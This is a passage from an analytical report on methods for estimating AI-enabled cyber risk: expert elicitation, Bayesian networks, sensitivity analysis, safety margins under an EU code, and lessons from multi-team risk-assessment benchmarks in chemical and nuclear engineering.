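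The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with different instructions. Unlike the simulated experts, the human experts grew less certain as they considered more capable AI models, which is reasonable for systems that nobody had yet seen.

Some of the simulated answers were impossible. The language model sometimes estimated a smaller uplift for an AI model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that this AI model could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value with AI that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

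A deeper objection is that the method is circular, because it uses one AI model to judge how dangerous another would be, and the two may share blind spots. If language models generally underestimate how useful they are to criminals, adding more simulated experts will only make the mistake look like a consensus. A provider could also choose the combination of language model and instructions that makes its product look safest.

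The available checks don't fully establish whether the language model's estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues report that it gave similar estimates, within 3.6 percentage points, whether they described an AI model's ability by its Cybench score or by its BountyBench score. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be biased. Agreement with human experts is better evidence, though nobody has shown that the experts were right either.

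Simulated experts seem most useful for a first pass to identify the most important factors, so that scarce human experts can concentrate on those. The comparison suggests that human experts should first estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, since the language model's estimates differed most from theirs on these factors.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables, called *nodes*, with arrows showing which nodes directly influence others. Each node has a set of possible states. A node without incoming arrows has a probability for each state. Every other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when an AI model has crossed a limit on cyber risk.

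Murray and colleagues also store their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the contrast with the scenario method is smaller than it may appear. But their networks are close to event trees. Each is a chain of attack steps whose probabilities depend on the AI model's score on one of the two tests. Jackson and colleagues want to include a wider set of influences, such as how easily criminals can get AI tools and how good the defences are, and to let evidence about any one of them change the probabilities throughout the network.

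The first step of the grid attack is a small example with three nodes. The first node is whether the criminals' new AI model gives them substantial help. Before testing the model, the analyst puts the chance of this at 40%. The second node is whether the grid operator has introduced a second login check, which she puts at 50%. Arrows run from both to the third node, which is whether an attempt to break into the office network succeeds.

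| AI model helps substantially | Second login check | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.3 |

To get the overall probability of a break-in, she weights each row by how likely it is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3

This is the same 0.3 as in the event tree, but now the analyst can update it. Suppose tests show that the AI model does help. Only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If she then learns that the operator has the second login check, only the last row remains, and the probability returns to 0.3. Because the safeguard has its own node, she can see that it cancels out the AI model's effect on this step, and that the probability would have been lower still (0.1) if the model had not helped.

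An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. Suppose the analyst learns that an attempt has succeeded, but doesn't know whether the AI model helps or whether the operator has the second login check. The two rows in which the AI model helps account for 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18 of the 0.3 probability of success, so the probability that it helps rises from 0.4 to 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6. The probability that the operator has the second login check falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A fault tree with fixed probabilities doesn't make these updates by itself.

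A fourth node can account for errors in the test. Suppose a test flags 90% of AI models that would help criminals and 20% of those that wouldn't. After a positive result, the probability that this model would help is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the probability of a break-in is about 0.39. An analyst who treated the test as infallible would put these probabilities at 1 and 0.45.

Analysts can combine expert judgment with data similarly. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a number of observations, with a larger number the more confident she is. The Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 counts as ten attempts, three of them successful. If the operator then records ten real attempts and six succeed, α becomes 9, β becomes 11, and the average rises from 0.3 to 0.45. If the expert had been more confident and her estimate had counted as 100 attempts, the same data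 would have raised the average only to about 0.33.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show where the evidence for the nodes could come from. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. This result could inform a node for how persuasive the messages are. Another node could represent the number of attacks, which an industry group put at about 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. But that rise began before criminals had today's AI tools, and it has other causes too. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products.

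They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs established historical data. This is not a strong reason, since Murray and colleagues run their simulations on expert estimates. Bayesian networks also need numerical inputs, often more than simulations do.

The main obstacle is the size of the tables. A yes-or-no node with two yes-or-no influences has four rows, as above. With five influences it has 32, and with ten it has 1,024. If each of five influences has four possible states, the table also has 1,024 rows. No expert could give a considered answer for every row of a table that large, and most combinations will never have occurred. Murray and colleagues avoid this by making each attack step depend only on the previous step and a test score, and by using AND and OR gates in place of full tables. As a result, their network can't be used to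 answer most other questions, such as how success at one step changes the chances of success at an earlier one.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues add that a standard Bayesian network can't contain feedback loops, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. It therefore can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Analysts can work around this by copying the network for each year and drawing arrows from one year's copy to the next. Even the three-node example would then need 15 nodes to cover five years, and someone would have to estimate how quickly operators learn from an attack.

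## How much the result depends on its assumptions

Every input to the grid example is an assumption, including the four step probabilities, the ten attempts a year and the absence of a dishonest employee. Together they give an estimate of 0.03 successful attacks a year. Suppose the provider will release its AI model only if this rate is no higher than 0.1 a year (an invented limit). The estimate is below the limit, and the true rate could be three times as high and still be below it. A sensitivity analysis shows which errors in the assumptions would be large enough to change the release decision.

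### Varying one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input at a time. The table shows the results of varying each input across the middle 90% of its Beta distribution from the earlier simulation.

| Step | Estimate | Range | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break into the office network | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.010 to 0.055 |
| 2. Reach the control computers | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.43 | 0.006 to 0.064 |
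| 3. Work out the commands | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.015 to 0.045 |
| 4. Black out the region | 0.1 | 0.006 to 0.28 | 0.002 to 0.085 |

Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles the result, so the most uncertain probability adds the most uncertainty to the result. This is the probability for step 4, which the experts know least about.

Changing any one step alone doesn't take the rate above 0.1, but if steps 1 and 2 are both at the top of their ranges, the rate is 0.118. When all four steps vary independently, about 6% of the simulated results are over the limit. A provider that varied only one step at a time would miss these combinations of unfavourable values and think its verdict was safe.

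### Sobol indices

*Sobol indices* come from a simulation in which all the inputs vary at once. They divide the variance of the result among the inputs. If *Y* is the result and *X*ᵢ is one input, the *first-order index* is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes *X*ᵢ at some value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as *X*ᵢ changes. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets the index as the share of the result's variance that analysts could expect to remove by learning the true value of *X*ᵢ.

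The *total index* also counts the effects that *X*ᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

For the grid attack, the indices are:

| Step | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.65, so the other 35% of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, such as high values at two steps in the same run. If the provider can pay for one more study, it should study the operator's defences (step 4) and can leave step 3 as a rough guess.

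According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), the usual procedure for computing these indices needs *N*(*p* + 2) runs of the risk model, where *p* is the number of inputs and *N* is the size of the random sample. With four inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 6,000 runs. A laptop can do these almost instantly for a formula this simple, so computing time is a poor reason to leave the indices out. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) applies the same indices to the probabilities in a Bayesian network's tables.

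Dividing the variance this way assumes that the inputs are independent. The indices also depend on the ranges the experts supplied, so if the experts are all overconfident about step 3, that step will look unimportant.

### Shapley values and stable rankings

A provider may also want to know how much of a change in risk each factor accounts for. Suppose an AI model raises the probability of success at step 1 from 0.3 to 0.45 and at step 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, so that successful attacks rise from 0.03 to 0.09 a year. Changing step 1 first adds 0.015 attacks a year, while changing it after step 2 adds 0.03. A factor's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over every possible order, which is 0.0225 for step 1 and 0.0375 for step 2. The values always add up to the whole change, here 0.06.

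Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values for their cyber risk models on a logarithmic scale. Because the factors in these models multiply, the order in which they are changed then makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. On that scale, step 2 would get 63% of the credit, because it doubles while step 1 grows by half.

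Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested using the ranking to check the quality of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues argue that the model is at least internally coherent if the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. The model may still be wrong about the world, but a stable ranking is enough for choosing which step to defend.

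### Bounds where no distribution is defensible

All of these methods need a probability distribution for each input. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) points out that where knowledge is poor, many of the people affected may not accept a distribution based on a few analysts' judgment. One alternative it lists is *probability bound analysis*, which combines probabilities with intervals.

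In the simplest form of the method, the analyst gives only a lowest and a highest value for each step, without claiming that any value between them is more likely than another. If the intervals are 0.2 to 0.4, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.05 to 0.2, the rate lies between 0.003 and 0.168 attacks a year. This range includes the limit of 0.1, so the rate could be above or below the limit.

Bounds can also deal with unknown dependence between the steps. Multiplying the four probabilities is correct because each is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose the experts had misunderstood, and had estimated each step separately for all attempts, whether or not the criminals would ever get that far. Multiplying these unconditional figures assumes that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the probability *P* that all four succeed can lie anywhere in the range

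max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ − 3) ≤ *P* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄)

Here the probability that an attempt succeeds ranges from 0 to 0.1, so ten attempts a year could produce between 0 and 1 successful attacks on average, instead of 0.03. The rate is 1 if the tenth of attempts that could beat the defences could also get through every other step, and 0 if the criminals who could beat the defences never get into the network.

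The lower end is implausible because people who are good at one part of hacking tend to be good at others. If success at the earlier steps never makes a later step less likely, the range narrows to between 0.03 and 1. Assuming that the steps are independent is then the most optimistic choice, although it may look neutral.

Asking for conditional probabilities avoids this problem if the condition includes the type of attacker. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used conditional probabilities for cyber attacks but did not adjust them for the attacker's skill, and they acknowledge neglecting correlation between the stages. For biological attacks, they proposed also conditioning on the type of attacker, because a team that has mastered one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next.

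### Errors that every step shares

Even correctly conditional probabilities can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the error in each step has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale, so that the true value is 95% likely to be within a factor of 2.7 of the estimate. If there are *n* steps, each with a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

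σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

If the four errors are independent (ρ = 0), they partly cancel out. The total has a standard deviation of 1, and the 95% range extends a factor of about 7 either way, from 0.004 to 0.21 attacks a year. If the errors are fully shared (ρ = 1), none of them cancel, so the standard deviation rises to 2 and the factor to about 50. That gives a range from 0.0006 to 1.5, but the upper end should be about 1.1 because the probability in step 3 can't exceed 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of about 22.

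The estimate is 0.03 in every case, but the chance that the true rate is above the limit rises from about 11% with independent errors to about 27% with shared errors. As in common-cause failure, where several components fail for the same reason, a shared error can make several estimates wrong at once.

When one AI model helps with every step, the estimates for those steps are likely to share errors. If analysts underestimate the model's general ability, they will underestimate its help at all four steps. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model that is good at writing malware to be good at evading detection too, and they observe that most current risk models assume independent inputs, usually without justification.

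Testing can cause the same problem. Anterola and colleagues cite results in which AI models got up to 59% further through a simulated attack on a company network when testers let them process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million. The gains showed no sign of leveling off. A provider that tests with a small token budget may therefore get low estimates for every step that depends on the test.

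Murray and colleagues' simulation captures some of this correlation by drawing each run's estimates from a single expert, but it can't capture a mistake that all the experts share. Analysts can account for shared mistakes by adding an uncertain input that raises or lowers the estimates for every step together. They would have to guess the size of this input, but leaving it out assumes it is zero.

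### Which assumptions would flip the verdict

For a release decision, it is often more useful to ask how far each assumption would have to change before the rate exceeded the limit of 0.1.

| Assumption | Value used | Value that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by criminals a year | 10 | Above 33 |
| Step 1 | 0.3 | None |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | Above 0.67 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | None |
| Step 4 | 0.1 | Above 0.33 |
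| Attempts by employees a year | 0 | Above 1.4 |
| Shared error in all four steps | None | True values more than 35% higher |

Even if every attempt got into the office network, the rate would reach the limit but not exceed it, so further research on step 1 alone can't change the decision. The last row is the most worrying because a 35% error in a single probability is small for an expert estimate, yet the same error at all four steps is enough to reverse the decision.

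Several small changes can also combine. The rate would be 0.045 with fifteen attempts a year instead of ten, 0.048 if the emergency response failed with probability 0.8 when the monitoring had missed the intrusion, and 0.055 with one attempt by an employee every two years. Each change alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but all three together give a rate of 0.112.

### Results from AI risk models

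Murray and colleagues measured how much each of their four factors contributed to the uncertainty in their nine cyber scenarios. They used *Borgonovo's delta*, which compares the whole distribution of the result before and after one factor becomes known. It suits lopsided distributions better than variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. All four factors contributed about equally. A provider that studies only one of them, for example by improving its tests of what an AI model can do, will therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

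The importance of individual attack steps was less consistent. Initial access, the step of getting into the victim's network, was among the largest contributors in many scenarios, but in some its contribution was negative. This may reflect real differences between attacks, or it may be another artifact of the simulated experts' narrower ranges.

Anterola and colleagues tested a verdict directly. They estimated that an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage if any customer could use it. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure borrowed from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. (The comparison is loose, because the Californian figure applies to a single incident and theirs is an annual total.)

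Their estimate leaves out the help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the damage came from low-skill attacks such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most mature. If better defences prevented three quarters of that damage, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion.

The total also scales with the estimated annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which is $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using $100 billion would reduce the $18 billion to about $3.7 billion, which is still above the reference. The verdict against open access therefore holds under both changes together, although the dollar figures vary widely.

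The verdict on access for vetted customers depends much more on its assumptions than the verdict on open access does. Vetted access would be acceptable only if vetting and monitoring cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under open access, and the researchers had no measurements of how well such safeguards work. They also chose the values for AI's effect themselves, for illustration, and did not run a simulation. Their tests show that the verdict on open access doesn't depend on the baseline or on defences against low-skill attacks, but an error in the assumed effect of AI could still affect it.

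### When the structure may be wrong

Changing a risk model's inputs doesn't test its structure, so it can't show that the four steps were the wrong way to describe the attack. Aven and Zio note that analysts typically treat uncertainty about structure separately, and that methods for it were less developed than methods for uncertain inputs.

The main way to test how much the result depends on its assumptions is to build several risk models. Suppose a second team thinks that success depends only on a criminal group's skill. In its risk model, a group either can carry out the whole attack or always fails, and 3% of attempts come from groups that can. Ten attempts a year then produce 0.3 successful attacks on average, which is ten times the first team's figure and three times the limit.

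Jackson and colleagues find such a disagreement informative because it shows which structural assumption matters most. Here, the provider should find out whether the same people tend to have all the necessary skills. When risk models with different structures give similar results, confidence in those results should rise. For choosing between safeguards, it may be enough that the models rank them in the same order.

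Analysts can also average the results with *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each risk model by how well it has predicted the data. With equal weights, the two teams' rates average 0.165, which is over the limit. Five years without a successful attack on the grid would have a probability of 0.86 under the first risk model and 0.22 under the second. Such a record would change the weights to 0.79 and 0.21 and lower the average to 0.086.

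Five years without an incident would thus be enough to get the AI model released, even though criminals could not have used it during those years. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where this kind of averaging has produced well-calibrated predictions. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. It seems better to report both 0.03 and 0.3 and explain why they differ than to give only the average.

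A more basic objection is that risk models can give similar results because they share a mistake. Suppose each of five risk models has an error of a factor of 7, as in the example of independent step errors above. If the five errors are independent, averaging the models' estimates on a logarithmic scale reduces the error to a factor of about 2.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is still about 6, and adding more equally correlated models would not bring it below 5.8.

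Shared assumptions are already common in this small field. Anterola and colleagues took their method from Murray and colleagues, and copied the step probabilities for one type of attacker from Murray's ransomware scenario, though they acknowledge that the attack they modelled has different bottlenecks. The copied probabilities did not enter their headline total, but agreement between the two sets would not have been evidence for either. Before analysts treat agreement between risk models as evidence, they should list what the models have in common and build at least one that avoids the most doubtful shared assumption. For the grid, that could be a model that estimates risk from the record of attacks on other utilities, without dividing an attack into steps.

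### Detail when data are poor

Many participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify complicated risk models. Detail can give a false sense of accuracy, and each new input may add another poorly supported assumption. The number of possible dependencies also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten. Modelling those dependencies requires more inputs, whose uncertainty may cancel out the benefit.

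Suppose the analyst splits each of the four steps of the grid attack in two. If each of the eight probabilities has the same error as each of the original four, the 95% range widens from a factor of 7 to a factor of 16 with independent errors, and from 50 to about 2,500 with shared ones. With shared errors, the experts would have to halve the error at each step to keep the range from widening. Splitting is worthwhile if the smaller steps are that much easier to estimate, perhaps because a test or an attack record covers one of them directly.

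Murray and colleagues argue that a detailed risk model allows a better sensitivity analysis, helps to identify the critical steps and shows where research would reduce uncertainty most. They are right that a simple risk model can hide its assumptions. If an expert says only that 0.3% of attacks succeed, the provider has no separate assumptions to vary, and that figure may be just as uncertain as one calculated by multiplying four estimates.

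How detailed a risk model should be depends on the decision it informs. A provider choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows the steps at which they act. To judge whether total risk is below a limit, a provider may get a more reliable estimate from a few broad factors, with ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, and can use a detailed model as a check. If the two estimates differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one set of ranges is too narrow.

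### The safety margin and assumption registers

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a *safety margin* when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For instance, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment. Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. Users may also get around the safeguards.

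The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, but a sensitivity analysis can suggest how large it should be. If errors at the four steps are independent, the estimate must be no more than about a seventh of the limit for the whole 95% range to be acceptable. For a limit of 0.1 attacks a year, that is 0.014. If the errors are fully shared, the estimate must be no more than 0.002. The estimate of 0.03 is well below the limit but too high in both cases.

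Providers can't always apply a margin in this form, because the Code's tiers for the four specified risks are based on capabilities. A provider could instead treat its AI model as having reached a tier once the model solves tasks somewhat easier than those the tier specifies. This would help account for weak testing and later improvements to the model. It would do little to account for a wrong estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, because test scores don't measure that.

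Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must describe the safety margin and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. The table of values that change the verdict is close to a draft list of those conditions. "More than 33 attempts a year" is a much more useful condition than "a significant change in the threat landscape", because someone can check whether it has happened. The provider would still need a source for the number of attempts, such as reports from grid operators, since it can't see most attacks itself.

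A *register of assumptions* extends this to the whole risk model. Jackson and colleagues propose using the register, which resembles the log in the PRA for AI framework, to decide what to recheck when new information arrives. The entry for the assumption of ten attempts a year might cite police records from before the AI model's release, rate confidence as low, give 33 as the critical value and name the person who checks new incident reports. The register would also need entries for things the analysts left out, such as the employee, because the risk model has no inputs for them that anyone would think to update.

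The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption, should trigger updates. A fixed schedule alone could be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. Under the Code, providers must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification, and generally at least every six months for their most capable AI models. Without a register, a provider could easily miss such evidence, because nobody would connect a news report about attacks on utilities with a number in last year's risk model.

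## Whether different teams reach the same result

A sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that a team has thought to vary, and a second team might start from different assumptions. The simplest way to find out how much this matters is to give several teams the same problem. Engineers have done this since at least the mid-1980s, and the teams' answers have often differed widely.

As Rae and colleagues argue, a method can't be very accurate if different teams get very different answers with it. The size of the disagreement also sets a minimum for the error. If two teams estimate the same frequency and the higher estimate is *D* times the lower, at least one team is wrong by a factor of √*D* or more. For example, if one team expects 0.003 successful attacks on the grid a year and another expects 0.3, *D* is 100, so at least one of them is off by a factor of ten or more.

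If two teams give different estimates of the same risk, at least one is wrong. The other may be exactly right, but an official who has received only one estimate can't tell whether it is the correct one. Agreement proves much less, since two teams that both estimate 0.03 may have taken their figures from the same paper. Disagreement shows an error only if the teams are estimating the same thing, and in practice they often are not.

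### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In a European exercise that ran from 1988 to 1990 (results published in 1992), 11 teams analysed the same ammonia facility. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the results differed very widely and that the organisers couldn't trace the causes in enough detail. A follow-up project, also called ASSURANCE, was meant to find them. In that project, seven teams analysed a plant with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). All the teams had the same documents, site visit and answers to their questions.

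Each team first looked for hazards with its own methods. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important events. Six teams then estimated how often each of 11 reference accidents would happen, while the seventh used no probabilities. The organisers found that the teams had assumed different facts about the plant, such as lengths ranging from 10 to 900 metres for the same pipe. The organisers then specified the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

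| Accident | First round | With the plant facts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipes was over what the plant looked like, and it largely disappeared. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as basically a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differed by a factor of more than 200. The gap widened for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

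The result for the truck's unloading arm came from one team that had divided the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. But trucks do sometimes move off while still connected, so this team may have had the best list of causes as well as the least accurate numbers.

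The teams agreed more on which accidents were likelier than on how often each would happen. In the first round, all six teams that used probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. The seventh team ranked it among the most likely because it counted the barriers that would have to fail, found only one or two, and did not consider how strong they were. The agreement among the six depended partly on their assumptions, since two of them would have ranked the refrigerated tank accident as the least likely if they had used the recalculated figures.

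Estimates of the consequences differed too. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the scenario's definition as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk. Lack of knowledge mattered most for a spill from a ship's tank into the river, where the teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

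Planners use such results to draw *risk contours*, lines on a map that join points of equal risk. Five teams produced contours that could be compared. For a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, the average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, and for 1 in a million, from 820 to 1,676 metres. Probabilities can differ greatly even where distances seem to agree fairly well, as in the second range. In the most pessimistic team's analysis, the risk fell tenfold between 1,310 and 1,676 metres.

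All the teams that calculated the risk to the population as a whole agreed that it was too high. The Dutch limit would have allowed an accident affecting 10 people once in 100,000 years, and the teams' estimates for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 people. This hundredfold difference did not change the conclusion, although the organisers had made agreement easier by inventing an unusually dense population around the plant.

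Lauridsen and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the analysts' own choices, such as which database to use and which causes to include, rather than to gaps in scientific knowledge. They also mention an earlier reliability exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. If the same is true in AI, a provider's stated range will understate how much another competent team's estimate might differ from the provider's.

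### Similar numbers for different reasons

Nuclear risk assessments need probabilities for mistakes by control room staff, and analysts have many competing methods for estimating them. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, describes a study in which 13 teams used 13 methods to predict how 14 crews would perform in a simulator in Norway. The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. The teams had identical information but disagreed about which factors were important and how much weight to give them. Because only one method had two teams, the organisers often couldn't tell whether a difference came from the method or from the people using it.

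*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem by having at least two teams use each method. Nine teams applied four methods to predict how four crews would perform in the simulator of a US plant. The teams still disagreed significantly, though less than in the international study. Some analysts took part in both studies, and most knew the earlier results, so they may have learned from them.

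Some methods produced fairly consistent probabilities, but when the organisers compared the reasoning, they found that teams with similar probabilities had sometimes reached them on different grounds. For example, the teams disagreed about how much of the risk came from misunderstanding the situation and how much from carrying out the response badly. This matters for safety because better alarms would help people understand the situation, while more practice would help them carry out the response.

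The analysts differed in how they divided up a task, how long they thought it would take and how much credit they gave crews for noticing their own mistakes. Unlike the teams in the international study, they could visit the plant and interview its trainers. They valued this, and it may have improved their predictions, but they formed different impressions from the interviews. Letting teams collect their own evidence may therefore improve each analysis but also make the results differ more.

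### What narrows the spread

The closest agreement comes from a Dutch exercise in which the teams were supposed to follow detailed national guidelines, known as the coloured books. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five combinations of methods and software on a hypothetical plant, and the results were largely within a factor of ten of each other. Rae and colleagues wrote that they could find no study that contradicted the very large differences in earlier exercises, but this one comes close. It suggests that analysts can avoid wide disagreement when they have a common procedure.

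The guidelines worked even though every participant departed from them somewhere, whether because of the software, for convenience or on principle. The differences were small for events that the books covered and larger where the method was less well established. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures, and thought that further improvement would be difficult unless the law required analysts to follow the books.

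Fixing the scenarios alone is much less effective. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine partners studied an imaginary hydrogen filling station. At first they could choose their own scenarios and methods, and their results were so different in kind that the organisers could hardly compare them. One team placed more than 20 scenarios in the red part of its risk matrix, while another placed all of its scenarios in the green part. The two teams had divided the probability and severity scales differently. The Code allows providers to report risk in a matrix, so one Model Report could show a risk as red while another showed the same risk as green.

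The organisers then specified four leaks, including the pressure and the size of the hole. For a leak inside the compressor building, the teams' estimates of how fast the gas would escape were within a factor of two. But their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The specification had not covered the strength of the walls, so one team assumed that they would give way early and release the pressure, while another assumed that they would hold.

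Teams can reach different results even when they use the same software. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 groups submitted 27 sets of predictions of how ammonia had spread in field trials. At any given distance, the predicted peak concentrations differed from the measurements by up to one or two orders of magnitude. Several groups used the same software, and in most cases their predictions still differed. Most of the programs agreed acceptably with the measurements when given appropriate inputs, and no type of program was clearly best. The choice of inputs therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of software.

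Teams that use the same software may be running different versions of it. The list of participants in ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* includes five sets of results from a program called PHAST, in three different versions. It is also hard to know what to hold constant across teams until several have tried the problem and disagreed. During the exercise, some predictions turned out to depend on the shape of the vapour cloud at its source, so the organisers went back to the old experiments and issued revised inputs.

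### The risk of being wrong together

Giving teams the same inputs can hide errors instead of removing them. After the ASSURANCE organisers fixed the pipe lengths, three of the six teams estimated the same frequency for a major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe, 0.9 per million years. All three had used nearly the same general failure rate, about one failure a year per 10 million metres of pipe. Their agreement doesn't show that this rate was right for the plant.

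The same could happen with AI. Suppose the AI Office told every provider to assume criminals attempt ten attacks on the grid a year. If the true number were 100, all the estimates would be ten times too low, and they would agree more closely than before. Without the instruction, the providers might have assumed 5, 20 and 200 attempts, and officials would at least have seen that nobody knew the number.

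Rae and colleagues suggest that several analyses by people with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's safety, even if the total risk estimates vary wildly. But this doesn't help an official who has to decide whether one estimate is below a limit.

A reasonable compromise would be to ask each provider for two estimates, one using a common set of inputs and one using its own. The first would make providers easier to compare, and the second would show where they think the common inputs are wrong. If most providers departed from a common figure in the same direction, the AI Office would have a reason to review it. The AI Office could standardise definitions immediately, because prescribing what counts as a blackout, for example, doesn't require anyone to accept a doubtful fact.

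### The nearest equivalents in AI

There seems to be no published exercise in which several independent teams analysed the same risk from the same AI model. Murray and colleagues had nine specialists answer the same questions about a ransomware attack, but all nine worked with one team's choice of scenario, attack steps and tests. In the chemical exercises, such choices caused much of the disagreement. The comparison between human and simulated experts has the same limitation. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber risk is not independent of Murray and colleagues' work, because it draws on it.

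Developers and outside evaluators sometimes assess the same AI model, as when METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. But a reviewer who starts from the company's analysis is likely to adopt some of its structure, even when disagreeing with its conclusion. To measure reproducibility, the evaluator would have to finish its own analysis before seeing the company's.

The Model Reports don't show whether different teams would reach the same result. Every signatory must analyse the same four risks, but each does so for its own AI model. If one company reports ten times the cyber risk of another, an official can't tell whether its AI model is more dangerous or its analysts are more pessimistic.

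AI teams will probably agree no better than the chemical engineers did. The engineers had failure records, well-understood physics and a plant they could visit, and some of their estimates still differed by a factor of thousands. AI risk analysts have much less evidence about how often people will attempt an attack, and no standard way to divide up most risks.

### An exercise for AI

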